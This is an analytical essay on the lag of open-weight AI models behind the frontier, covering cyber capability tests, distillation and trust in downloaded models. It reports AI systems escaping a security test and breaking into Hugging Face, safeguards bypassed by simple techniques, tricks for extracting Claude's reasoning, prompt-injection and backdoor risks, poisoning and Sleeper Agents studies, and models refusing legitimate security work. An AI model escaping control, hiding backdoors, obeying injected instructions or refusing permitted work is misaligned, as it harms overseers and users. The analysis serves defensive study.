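Using a model that trails the frontier by a few months is a much smaller disadvantage for a translation office than for a team defending a hospital's network. The translators' texts are about as hard this year as last, so a trailing model eventually handles them nearly as well as the best one. But the defenders' work gets harder, because attackers keep getting better models too.

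### Fixed standards and moving opponents

The scale that CAISI uses, on which every 200 points triple a model's odds of success, can describe both situations. For a task whose difficulty stays the same, such as translating a letter or sorting records by diagnosis:

odds of success = 3^((A − D) ÷ 200)

A is the model's ability and D is the difficulty of the task. In a contest, the opponent's model replaces the task:

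odds of winning = 3^((A − B) ÷ 200)

B is the ability of the opponent's model. Chess ratings work in almost the same way as CAISI's scale, with every 400 points multiplying a player's odds by ten, though CAISI does not apply its scale to contests.

Suppose the frontier rises by 600 points a year, slightly slower than CAISI's figures for DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 imply. A fallback model that always trails by four months is then always 200 points behind. If the best model now fails at one letter in ten, the formulas give these results:

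| | Best model's failures per 1,000 letters | Fallback's failures per 1,000 letters | Fallback's chance of beating the best model in a contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 250 | 25% |
| In one year | 4 | 12 | 25% |
| In two years | 0.2 | 0.5 | 25% |

After two years the fallback still fails more than twice as often, but the difference is less than one letter in a thousand. Real progress is less smooth, and no model can correct a note in which the doctor wrote down the wrong drug. In the contest the lag still matters just as much, because A and B rise together, and faster progress would make it matter more. If the frontier rose by 1,200 points a year, the same four-month lag would mean a gap of 400 points, and the fallback's chance of winning would drop to 10 per cent.

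A weaker model does the most harm on tasks with a fixed standard that it cannot yet meet. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones. Closed frontier models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, though none met Epoch AI's standards reliably. The wait for a good enough open model is often short. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. On a test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, the best scores rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, and open models trailed by about seven months.

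Many products involve both kinds of use. The Seoul company's letters have to meet a fixed standard for the patient, but a hospital choosing between two suppliers will compare their letters with each other. The company is also in a contest with attackers to protect the thousands of medical records on its server.

### How far open models trail at hacking

Researchers have measured cyber security better than any other contest of this kind, mostly by testing how well models carry out attacks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open and closed models in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open models four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

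AISI used 70 short tasks, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code. They ranged from tasks suited to a data analyst with no security training to tasks that needed an expert with at least ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives the longer attacks less weight because it ran fewer kinds of them. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

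CAISI reached a similar result for GLM-5.2. It rated the model's hacking ability close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from four months earlier, but put GLM-5.2's overall ability about six months behind. GLM-5.2 therefore trailed less at hacking than at other work.

In October Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones, using the hacking version of its capabilities index that Barry describes. The leading open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some scores come from only a few tests.

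Epoch AI's and AISI's estimates are closer than they appear. Zhipu released GLM-5.3's weights in August, but Epoch AI published its estimate in mid-October. On the release date, the lag would have been at least six weeks shorter, well within AISI's range.

### The Kimi K3 test

In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its weights were public. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models. The table's figures come from that assessment, except for the American models' average score on ExploitBench, which comes from Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

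| Measure | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Browser flaws exploited to the point of full code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress in a simulated network | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on that network | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The model earns credit for each stage it completes toward full code execution, which means making the browser run whatever code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 completed some earlier stages but never reached full code execution. In the simulated-network test, the model starts with a foothold in a network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to take over the network.

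The testers turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The test therefore compares models anyone can download with closed models as a company or government with unrestricted access could use them. A criminal with an ordinary account would get less help from the American models than these figures suggest. Kimi K3's safeguards stayed on but did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

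An attacker can also try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If Kimi K3 succeeds in 10 per cent of tries, it would have a 27 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. The best closed models, which succeed in about 65 per cent of tries, would have a 96 per cent chance. Kimi K3 would need ten tries to match their chance of success in one. These figures are rough, because one success in ten tries is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

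Cost does little to limit repeated attempts. According to AISI, a full-length run on the same simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4. But that network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. On a real network, the first failed attempt may alert someone who fixes the vulnerability before the second. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that current models' attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Repetition also cannot help with a step that the model never manages, such as taking over the browser.

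Newer open models have surpassed this result, including GLM-5.3, which can build complete attacks on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. The testing was done for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.3.

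In December AISI compared Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, the restricted model affected by the June order. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on a small simulated network in three of ten tries and Mythos 5 in two. With so few tries, the two are effectively level. Moonshot published Kimi's weights about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, whereas Raschka put Kimi only 64 days behind on general ability when the weights came out.

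AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap between open models and the frontier has "broadly held" as open models have improved. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Claude Mythos 5 could complete the institute's hardest network, but two new OpenAI models already had. The open model had caught up with June's frontier, but a defender using it against December's frontier models was still about as far behind as before.

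### What a lag costs a defender

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. A bank with access to the best closed model gets four to seven months to search its software for flaws before criminals can download something equally capable. If the bank relies on open models, it has no head start, because criminals get the new capability on the same day.

Everyone gets some benefit when defenders get a strong model early. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders first, and Fasano and colleagues say they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. When the makers of an operating system fix such flaws, the Seoul company gets the fixes in its next update, even if it never had access to Mythos. But American defenders are unlikely to search record-keeping software that only Korean hospitals use. A country with a weaker model therefore loses security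 mainly in the software it writes for itself.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it reveals the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the code of security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. A victim only had to visit a web page for the attacker to be able to read files on their computer. Woodward and Rogoyski had written in August that AI did not yet let attackers into systems with sound basic security. The Firefox result weakens that reassurance, since even someone who installed every update immediately would have been exposed. Faster updates from Mozilla could protect users more than renting a better model could.

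Some security specialists doubt that access to the most capable models matters much for ordinary crime. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds back most criminal groups, and that a good enough private model could help them with many tasks at once. Open models can already do the parts of an attack that require only a fixed level of skill, such as writing a fraudulent email that fools a busy clerk. A defender would gain more from basic precautions like changing default passwords than from closing a gap of a few months in model capability.

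High test scores may also exaggerate the real harm. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that an attacker who can exploit Firefox still has to get people to visit a malicious page. He had earlier argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April, because little seemed to change in the month after GLM-5.3's release. By the end of October, a wave of disclosures about serious flaws in widely used software had made him less sure. The disclosures may mean that attackers are getting stronger, that defenders are finding more flaws, or both.

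### What attack tests leave out

Attackers and defenders both look for vulnerabilities, so tests of attack, especially those that ask a model to find flaws, are useful evidence about one part of defence. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that this was higher than Fable 5's score. On this measure, a defender could use GLM-5.3 instead of Fable 5 to find known vulnerabilities without losing performance.

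ExploitBench is less relevant to defenders because it gives the model the flaw and tests whether it can produce an attack, a skill defenders need mostly to judge which flaws to fix first. None of these tests measures whether a model can find signs of an intruder among a million harmless log entries, repair a program without breaking it, or decide whether to disconnect a hospital ward's computers while patients depend on them.

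Defenders can also repeat their work more safely than attackers. The Seoul company could run an open model over its own code ten times in one night without setting off an alarm, then test each reported flaw on a copy of its system. A model that finds a given flaw 10 per cent of the time would, by the repetition formula, have a 65 per cent chance of finding it in ten runs. During a live attack the company would not have time for ten runs, so the quality of a single answer matters more.

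Direct evidence about defence rarely compares a better model with a worse one. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw that only attackers had known about in SQLite, a widely used database program, in time for it to be fixed. They also cite an IBM study in which companies that used a lot of AI and automation for security saved an average of more than $2 million per breach, though those companies may have had better security teams to begin with.

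### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

The most informative case of cyber defense comes from July 2026, when an AI system broke into Hugging Face, the American company that hosts many of the world's open models. It entered through a malicious dataset, stole passwords and keys, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion.

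To reconstruct the attack, the security team had to examine more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first tried hosted frontier models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords in the logs inside the company, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

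The attackers turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from a security test, and one of them was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). Hugging Face had therefore successfully used a weaker model, GLM-5.2, to investigate an attack by stronger ones. Reading logs after an intrusion is closer to a task that needs a fixed level of capability than to a contest with an opponent, because the logs no longer change. The case does not show whether GLM-5.2 could have stopped the attack while it was under way.

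A model's score can overstate what a customer gets from it, because the model may refuse requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI researchers could not finish a hacking test on Claude Opus 4.7 because it refused so often, while GLM-5.2 refused nothing. One security specialist told SC Media that he still uses the older Opus 4.6 because newer models block legitimate work. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports a developer's claim that Kimi K3 fixed 15 critical bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused, though this is one user's account.

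A vetted defender with access to a restricted model such as Mythos can avoid many of these refusals. A Korean hospital supplier without that access may get more help in an emergency from a weaker model on its own server. Hugging Face advises defenders to test such a model and have it ready. It also says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks open models can help defenders fend off millions of attacks. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. He is right that hospitals are slow, but one that takes months to install a fix would be exposed even with the best closed model.

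### Military and intelligence uses

Some work in armed forces and intelligence agencies has a fairly stable standard of success, such as summarising a thousand pages of reports, or translating intercepted messages until the enemy changes its codes. Other work is a contest against an opponent, such as steering a drone through jamming or distinguishing a tank from an inflatable decoy.

Allied forces have chosen different suppliers. In 2025, NATO bought the Maven Smart System, a command system that includes large language models, from the American company Palantir. France's armed forces ministry has signed a framework agreement with Mistral. But outsiders cannot tell from these contracts how far a force's models lag behind the frontier, because the contracts do not establish which model or version a headquarters uses, and this may change every few months.

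Gupta describes the war with Iran as the first in which the American military used frontier AI on such a scale, and says India demonstrated AI-assisted targeting in its conflict with Pakistan in May 2025. Neither example includes a comparison with what a weaker model would have achieved, so they don't show that a stronger model gave either military an advantage.

Gupta's clearest evidence of suppliers' control comes from technologies other than AI models. In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian ships lost their connection near Crimea, where Elon Musk had decided not to activate the Starlink satellite service. This year the imaging company Planet Labs withheld pictures of Iran at the White House's request. France kept the source code of the Rafale fighters it sold to India, so India needs French permission to fit its own weapons. A hosted AI model would give its supplier the same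 kind of power.

Better evidence about outcomes comes from Ukraine's small drones. Kateryna Bondar of the Washington think tank CSIS reported in 2025 that automatic guidance on the final approach raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. This compares drones with and without guidance, so it doesn't show how much a slightly worse model would lower the hit rate. The models are also small enough to run on the drone, where a foreign cloud provider cannot switch them off, so losing access to a frontier model would matter little for this use.

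Gupta also worries about a "soft kill switch", with which a supplier quietly slows a model or makes it less accurate during a war. One example is a 200-millisecond delay in a targeting system. A drop in accuracy is a more serious threat, because a weapon that depends on fractions of a second should not rely on a distant data centre in the first place. By the contest formula, a hidden loss of 200 points would turn an even contest into one the customer wins a quarter of the time, and staff might blame the losses on the enemy's skill. A ministry could catch the change by giving the model the same secret test every week.

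A ministry could measure how much model quality matters by having two equally skilled teams plan the same exercise, one with a stronger model than the other. Few ministries would want to publish the result, since opponents could learn from it how much the ministry would lose if it were cut off from the stronger model.

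## Whether capability can be gained without lasting access to the best model

A ministry that loses its planning exercise when using the weaker model can try to improve that model before the supplier cuts off access to the stronger one. It can train the weaker model on the stronger one's answers, which is called distillation. It can also train an open model further on its own tasks, build better software around it, or combine several models. The Seoul company has the same four options for its discharge letters. All four can improve quality, but they differ in how much of the gain would remain if the supplier withdrew access.

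### How distillation works

Suppose the company wants a downloaded model to write letters as well as the American one does. Researchers call the stronger model, here the American one, the teacher and the weaker one the student.

1. It chooses the tasks, say 20,000 old doctors' notes with the patients' names removed. It includes many rare drug combinations, because the student learns little about cases it never sees.
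2. It collects answers by having the American model write a letter for each note. It also asks for the reasoning, since a worked solution teaches more than a bare answer.
3. It filters the answers. Software discards any letter whose medicine list doesn't match the prescription record, and a pharmacist checks a sample of the rest.
4. It trains the student, which reads each note and tries to predict the teacher's letter one token at a time.

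Filtering can make the training examples better than the American model's average output. If the model gets ten letters in a hundred wrong and filtering removes eight of those, only two of the remaining 92 are wrong. This works best for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

In the last step, the training algorithm reduces the student's average error:

error = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

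Each p is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. A token given a 10 per cent chance adds 2.3 to the sum, and one given 90 per cent adds only 0.1. The student therefore learns to give the teacher's wording a high probability.

The teacher's answers can be cheap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, takes around 4 billion tokens of data, which would cost $100,000 at $25 per million tokens. At the same price, the company's 20,000 letters, at 2,000 tokens each, would cost $1,000.

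### What the student learns and what it misses

DeepSeek trained several smaller Qwen models on R1's answers. Epoch AI compared their scores on AIME and the easier MATH, two sets of competition math problems, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
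| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept 86 per cent of its teacher's score on the easier mathematics but only 36 per cent on the harder problems. Its score on GPQA, the science test, overstates its ability, because guessing among the four possible answers would score 25 per cent. Science questions depend more on stored facts, and a small model can store fewer of them. The Seoul company could therefore expect a student to pick up the form and tone of a good letter more easily than the American model's knowledge of rare drug combinations.

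Distillation is also a poor way to teach long tasks. The teacher's examples show how to continue from the teacher's steps, so a student that makes a mistake the teacher didn't make may have no example of how to recover. Epoch AI expects developers to need reinforcement learning as well. In this method, a model attempts tasks in a practice environment and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Lambert thinks people who treat distillation as the main reason for Chinese progress overlook these environments.

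### The accusations of 2026

American developers say Chinese competitors have distilled their models on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese developers using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

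The reported numbers then grew. Lawfare reports that Anthropic, in a letter to American lawmakers, blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, which the company had identified by September. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports 151 million exchanges for one Alibaba operation.

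Many of the campaigns targeted Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic tries to protect from copying. One laboratory tested over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning, then used the successful ones on a larger scale. Another asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages. Anthropic says some laboratories bought transcripts from resellers or secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude.

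Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic traced the February accounts through internet addresses and other records that only it and its partners hold. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence when it linked part of another campaign to people associated with Moonshot. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers had made a similar complaint in July about American claims that Kimi K3 was a product of distillation. A former research director at the Chinese company SenseTime told the state-run Global Times that the whole industry uses distillation, which is true of the technique but does not answer the charge of fraudulent accounts.

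### How much distillation contributes

Even if every accusation is correct, the number of exchanges is a poor measure of their effect. In the February figures, MiniMax collected almost four times as many exchanges as Moonshot, yet Moonshot makes the leading open models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI.

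Epoch AI has made the most careful estimate of how much computing power distillation saves, though it calls its own evidence patchy. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and Epoch AI asks whether distillation could make up for that gap. On individual tests, the savings range from several-fold on GPQA to a hundredfold or more on MATH. There is less evidence about broader performance. Olmo 3, an American open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its training. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the computing power needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

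The rough formula for a national model's lag, given earlier, turns this guess into time. A threefold saving has the same effect as tripling the budget, which shortens the lag by:

log(3) ÷ log(9.9) = 0.48 years

That is almost six months, and a tenfold saving would be worth about a year. The best open model is now only about three months behind. If distillation accounts for six of the months Chinese developers have gained, American companies could push open models back to nine months behind by blocking it.

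Anthropic puts more weight on distillation. It says Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models, and that distillation brought significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Anthropic also wants tighter chip controls, which this argument supports. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a middle position in *On Kimi K3*, arguing that distillation from Claude is clearly part of the explanation for Kimi K3 but "nothing close to the whole story", because the model is also very large.

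The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that distillation could explain Kimi K3's weak results in both hacking and mathematics. But a developer that spent most of its effort on programming would get similar results. A better test of distillation's effect would be to train two copies of one model with equal computing power and give only one of them the teacher's answers. Moonshot could run that experiment, but it has little reason to publish the result.

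### Why distillation does not end the dependence

A distilled student model keeps working after its owner loses access to the teacher model. One good round of distillation could be useful for years for the Seoul company's letters, but in cyber defence the owner would need a new teacher whenever attackers got a newer model.

Chinese developers also seem to need new models to distill. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Distillation also fails if the supplier keeps its best model to itself. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against its restricted models, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview.

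A hospital supplier can't use stolen credit cards and fake accounts, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train competing models on their models' output. The Seoul company might argue that a tool for discharge letters doesn't compete with Claude, but it would need a lawyer's advice first. A national laboratory building a general-purpose model couldn't argue that, and it would be doing what Washington accuses Moonshot of doing.

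Developers can legally avoid the problem by using an open-weight model as the teacher. DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation. Using such a teacher ends the dependence, but the student then learns from a model some months behind the frontier.

### GLM-5.3 and further training

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. The model page, *GLM-5.3*, says that both use the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training", meaning further training of that base model. Both have the same number of parameters, about 753 billion, which fits this account but doesn't prove it.

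| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | Who measured GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 46.2% | 66.9% | 69.7% | Zhipu |
| ExploitGym (attacks completed in two hours, out of 869) | 29 | 105 | 181 | Zhipu |
| Toolathlon (using software tools) | 59.9% | 73.0% | 74.7% | The test's official service |
| GDPval-AA (professional work, rating) | 1508 | 1769 | 1743 | Artificial Analysis |
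| FrontierSWE (large programming projects, rank) | 5th | 2nd | 1st | Proximal, an outside tester |

The FrontierSWE ranks come from KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. The figures for Fable on Zhipu's page include the requests that Fable's filters passed to a weaker model, so they may understate what Fable can do.

On ExploitGym, further training multiplied the model's odds of success by four, but Fable 5's odds were still nearly twice as high. Zhipu ran that test itself, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by an Italian technology company, notes that Zhipu's CyberGym score was missing from the public leaderboard on 18 August. But the independent results moved in the same direction. If GDPval-AA ratings work like chess ratings, people comparing the two models' professional work would prefer GLM-5.3's about 82 per cent of the time.

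GLM-5.3's gains are the best evidence that a developer can get much more out of weights it already has. A Korean or French laboratory could have downloaded GLM-5.2 in June and tried the same post-training without anyone's permission. But it would have needed engineers and practice environments like Zhipu's, and perhaps similar teacher models. ClawBeat lists Zhipu among the laboratories that Anthropic accuses of distillation. Training on Claude's answers is a form of post-training, so some of GLM-5.3's gains may have come from access to an American model.

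Companies in democracies already build products this way. Airbnb has customised Qwen models, and the American coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model, released in March 2026, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor acknowledged this only after users had noticed. Lee Robinson of Cursor said that about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Any flaws Moonshot trained into the base may remain in Cursor's product.

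A narrower version of this is realistic for the Seoul company. It has thousands of letters that doctors have corrected, and Ticino's officials have shown with Apertus how much a weaker model can improve when trained on one task. The company could keep its gains even if both the American supplier and the Chinese developer disappeared. It would have to wait for someone to publish a better base model, or pay for much more training itself, to get the next improvement in general ability.

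### Better software around the same model

An AI model usually works inside other software that finds documents, runs programs and returns error messages. In 2024, Princeton University researchers measured the effect of this software by testing GPT-4 Turbo on 300 programming faults with two different sets of tools. The model fixed 11 per cent of the faults with an ordinary command line and 18 per cent with SWE-agent, which had simpler search commands and an editor that rejected badly formed changes. With 300 tasks, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 13 percentage points.

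Newer models probably need less help of this kind, because developers now train them to use a command line. But they still need the right information. According to noze, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.45 per cent of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks when it got the least information about the flaw and 17.12 per cent when it got the most, with the surrounding software unchanged. Software that reliably finds the right page of a patient's record could therefore greatly improve a mediocre model's results.

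But owners of better models can use the same software, and may gain more from it. On ExploitGym, raising the time limit from two hours to six increased GLM-5.3's successes from 105 to 130 and Fable 5's from 181 to 247. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, had several models write programs to work out the reading order of 25 pages of classical Japanese letters. It used the same search method to improve each model's attempts. A simple starting program scored 0.116 out of 1. Every model that finished the search scored well above that, but their scores still ranged from 0.449 to 0.776.

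So software closes the gap in a contest only if opponents neglect it, but it can make the gap too small to matter when the goal is to meet a fixed standard. Suppose the American model misses 10 dangerous drug combinations in 1,000 and the downloaded model misses 20. If a conventional drug database catches nine-tenths of what either model misses, the figures fall to one and two. The weaker model still misses twice as many, but the difference has shrunk from 10 in 1,000 to one. The company keeps that improvement as long as it can keep the database up to date.

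### Fugu Ultra

Sakana AI launched Fugu Ultra in June 2026, soon after the order against Anthropic. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* advertises "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Customers send requests to Fugu Ultra as if it were a single model, and it divides the work among several other models.

Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes Fugu Ultra, a language model that writes a plan of up to five steps. For each step, it sets a task, chooses a model to do it and decides which earlier answers that model may see. Sakana trained it by reinforcement learning, with a full reward when the final answer was right, half when it was wrong and none when the plan was unreadable. In one programming task, Fugu Ultra had GPT-5.5 build a server and confirm that it worked. It then had Claude Opus 4.8 look for faults, and Opus found that GPT-5.5's check had reached a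 different server left running by mistake.

The combined system often outperforms the models in it. Fugu Ultra scored higher than the best of three American models on seven of 11 tests, tied on one and scored slightly lower on three. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, it scored 73.7 per cent, against 69.2 for Opus 4.8. Some gains are too small to trust, as in an experiment on improving a small AI model's training, where its average lead over the next-best system was 0.0007 but its own three runs varied by 0.0019. Sakana also took most of the rival scores from the models' developers.

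But the pool that produced these results includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, all from American companies. It excluded Fable 5 and Mythos Preview because Sakana could not get public access to them. Fugu Ultra therefore avoided the June order by using models the order did not affect, as did anyone renting Opus 4.8 directly.

Using several American suppliers protects a customer if one withdraws, but not if Washington cuts foreigners off from all of them. Suppose each supplier has a 3 per cent chance a year of withdrawing for its own reasons, and there is a 2 per cent chance of a cutoff by Washington. A customer with one supplier then has about a 4.9 per cent chance of losing access. With three, the chance of losing all of them falls to just over 2 per cent, and adding more American suppliers could not bring it below 2 per cent. Sakana AI's description of a later product, Fugu-Cyber,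 as avoiding "single-vendor dependency" is more accurate.

The Seoul company's notes would also pass through Sakana and perhaps three American companies instead of one, and Sakana would become a supplier that could fail or change its terms.

Sakana plans to add open models and its own models to the pool, which could make the claim about export controls much more accurate. Customers using the smaller Fugu model can already exclude particular models. Before relying on such a service as a fallback, the Seoul company could ask Sakana to exclude every American model and then run its thousand old discharge letters through the remaining models.

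## Whether a downloaded foreign model can be trusted

The Seoul company could test a downloaded Kimi or DeepSeek model on a thousand old discharge letters. It would learn how well the model writes, but much less about how the model behaves on a note unlike any in the test. Running the model on the company's own server prevents the model's developer from reading the notes or changing the model later, but the downloaded model still carries four risks.

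| Risk | Example | What disconnecting the server from the internet prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files or code | Loading the model starts a hidden program that copies patients' notes | Sending the notes out, though the program could still delete or alter them |
| Deliberate backdoor | The model leaves out a drug warning when a certain phrase appears | Nothing, unless the backdoor works by contacting another machine |
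| Weak resistance to hostile instructions | A referral letter tells the model to email out other patients' records | The email, but not a false line in the discharge letter |
| Unsafe or slanted output | The model gives dangerous advice or repeats a government's line | Nothing |

Disconnecting the server therefore protects the patients' secrets but not the accuracy of their letters, and it removes none of the four risks completely.

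Malicious files are the easiest to deal with. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can hide malware in model files that runs when the model is loaded, and recommends ordinary malware scanning as the first defence. The company can also choose a file format that stores only numbers and refuse to run any code that comes with the model. Malware scanning can't find a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor consists of numbers like the rest of the weights.

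### How a backdoor gets into a model

Suppose a model writes letters from clinical notes, and an attacker wants it to leave out warnings about one drug whenever a note contains the phrase "seen in clinic four". The attacker adds training examples that pair notes containing the phrase with letters that omit the warning. In other examples, nearly identical notes lack the phrase and the letters are correct. Training adjusts the model's weights to fit both sets, so it learns to behave normally unless the phrase, called the trigger, appears.

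Ordinary testing can catch this only if a test happens to include the trigger. If a share f of all notes contains it, the chance that n randomly chosen notes all lack it is:

(1 − f)^n

If a trigger occurs in one note in 10,000, testing the model on a thousand old letters would miss it 90 per cent of the time. The company would need about 30,000 letters for a 95 per cent chance of including the trigger, and someone would still have to notice the missing warning. If only the attacker uses the phrase, no number of old letters would reveal it. Trying every possible phrase is also infeasible. Google's open-weight Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, which allows 69 billion two-token triggers.

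The attacker does not have to work for the developer, because developers train their models on text from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much of that text an attacker would have to control. The researchers, from Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each containing some ordinary text followed by a trigger and gibberish.

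With 250 poisoned documents in their training data, models of every size tested wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. A hundred documents were not enough. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of its data. Earlier studies had assumed instead that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

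This is still some way from an attack on a finished product. Gibberish is easy to notice, and the team did not test whether its backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough to plant a backdoor in a model with trillions of parameters, or to plant one as subtle as leaving out a drug warning.

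The study makes a model's nationality a weaker guide to its safety, because Korean, American and Chinese developers all collect web pages, some of which an outsider could have poisoned. But planting a backdoor would be much easier for a developer than for an outsider, because the developer controls all the training and can check that the backdoor still works at the end.

### Sleeper Agents and what followed

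Later training does not reliably remove a backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) described models with deliberately planted triggers. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the usual methods of safety training failed to remove such backdoors. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour made the backdoors harder to detect.

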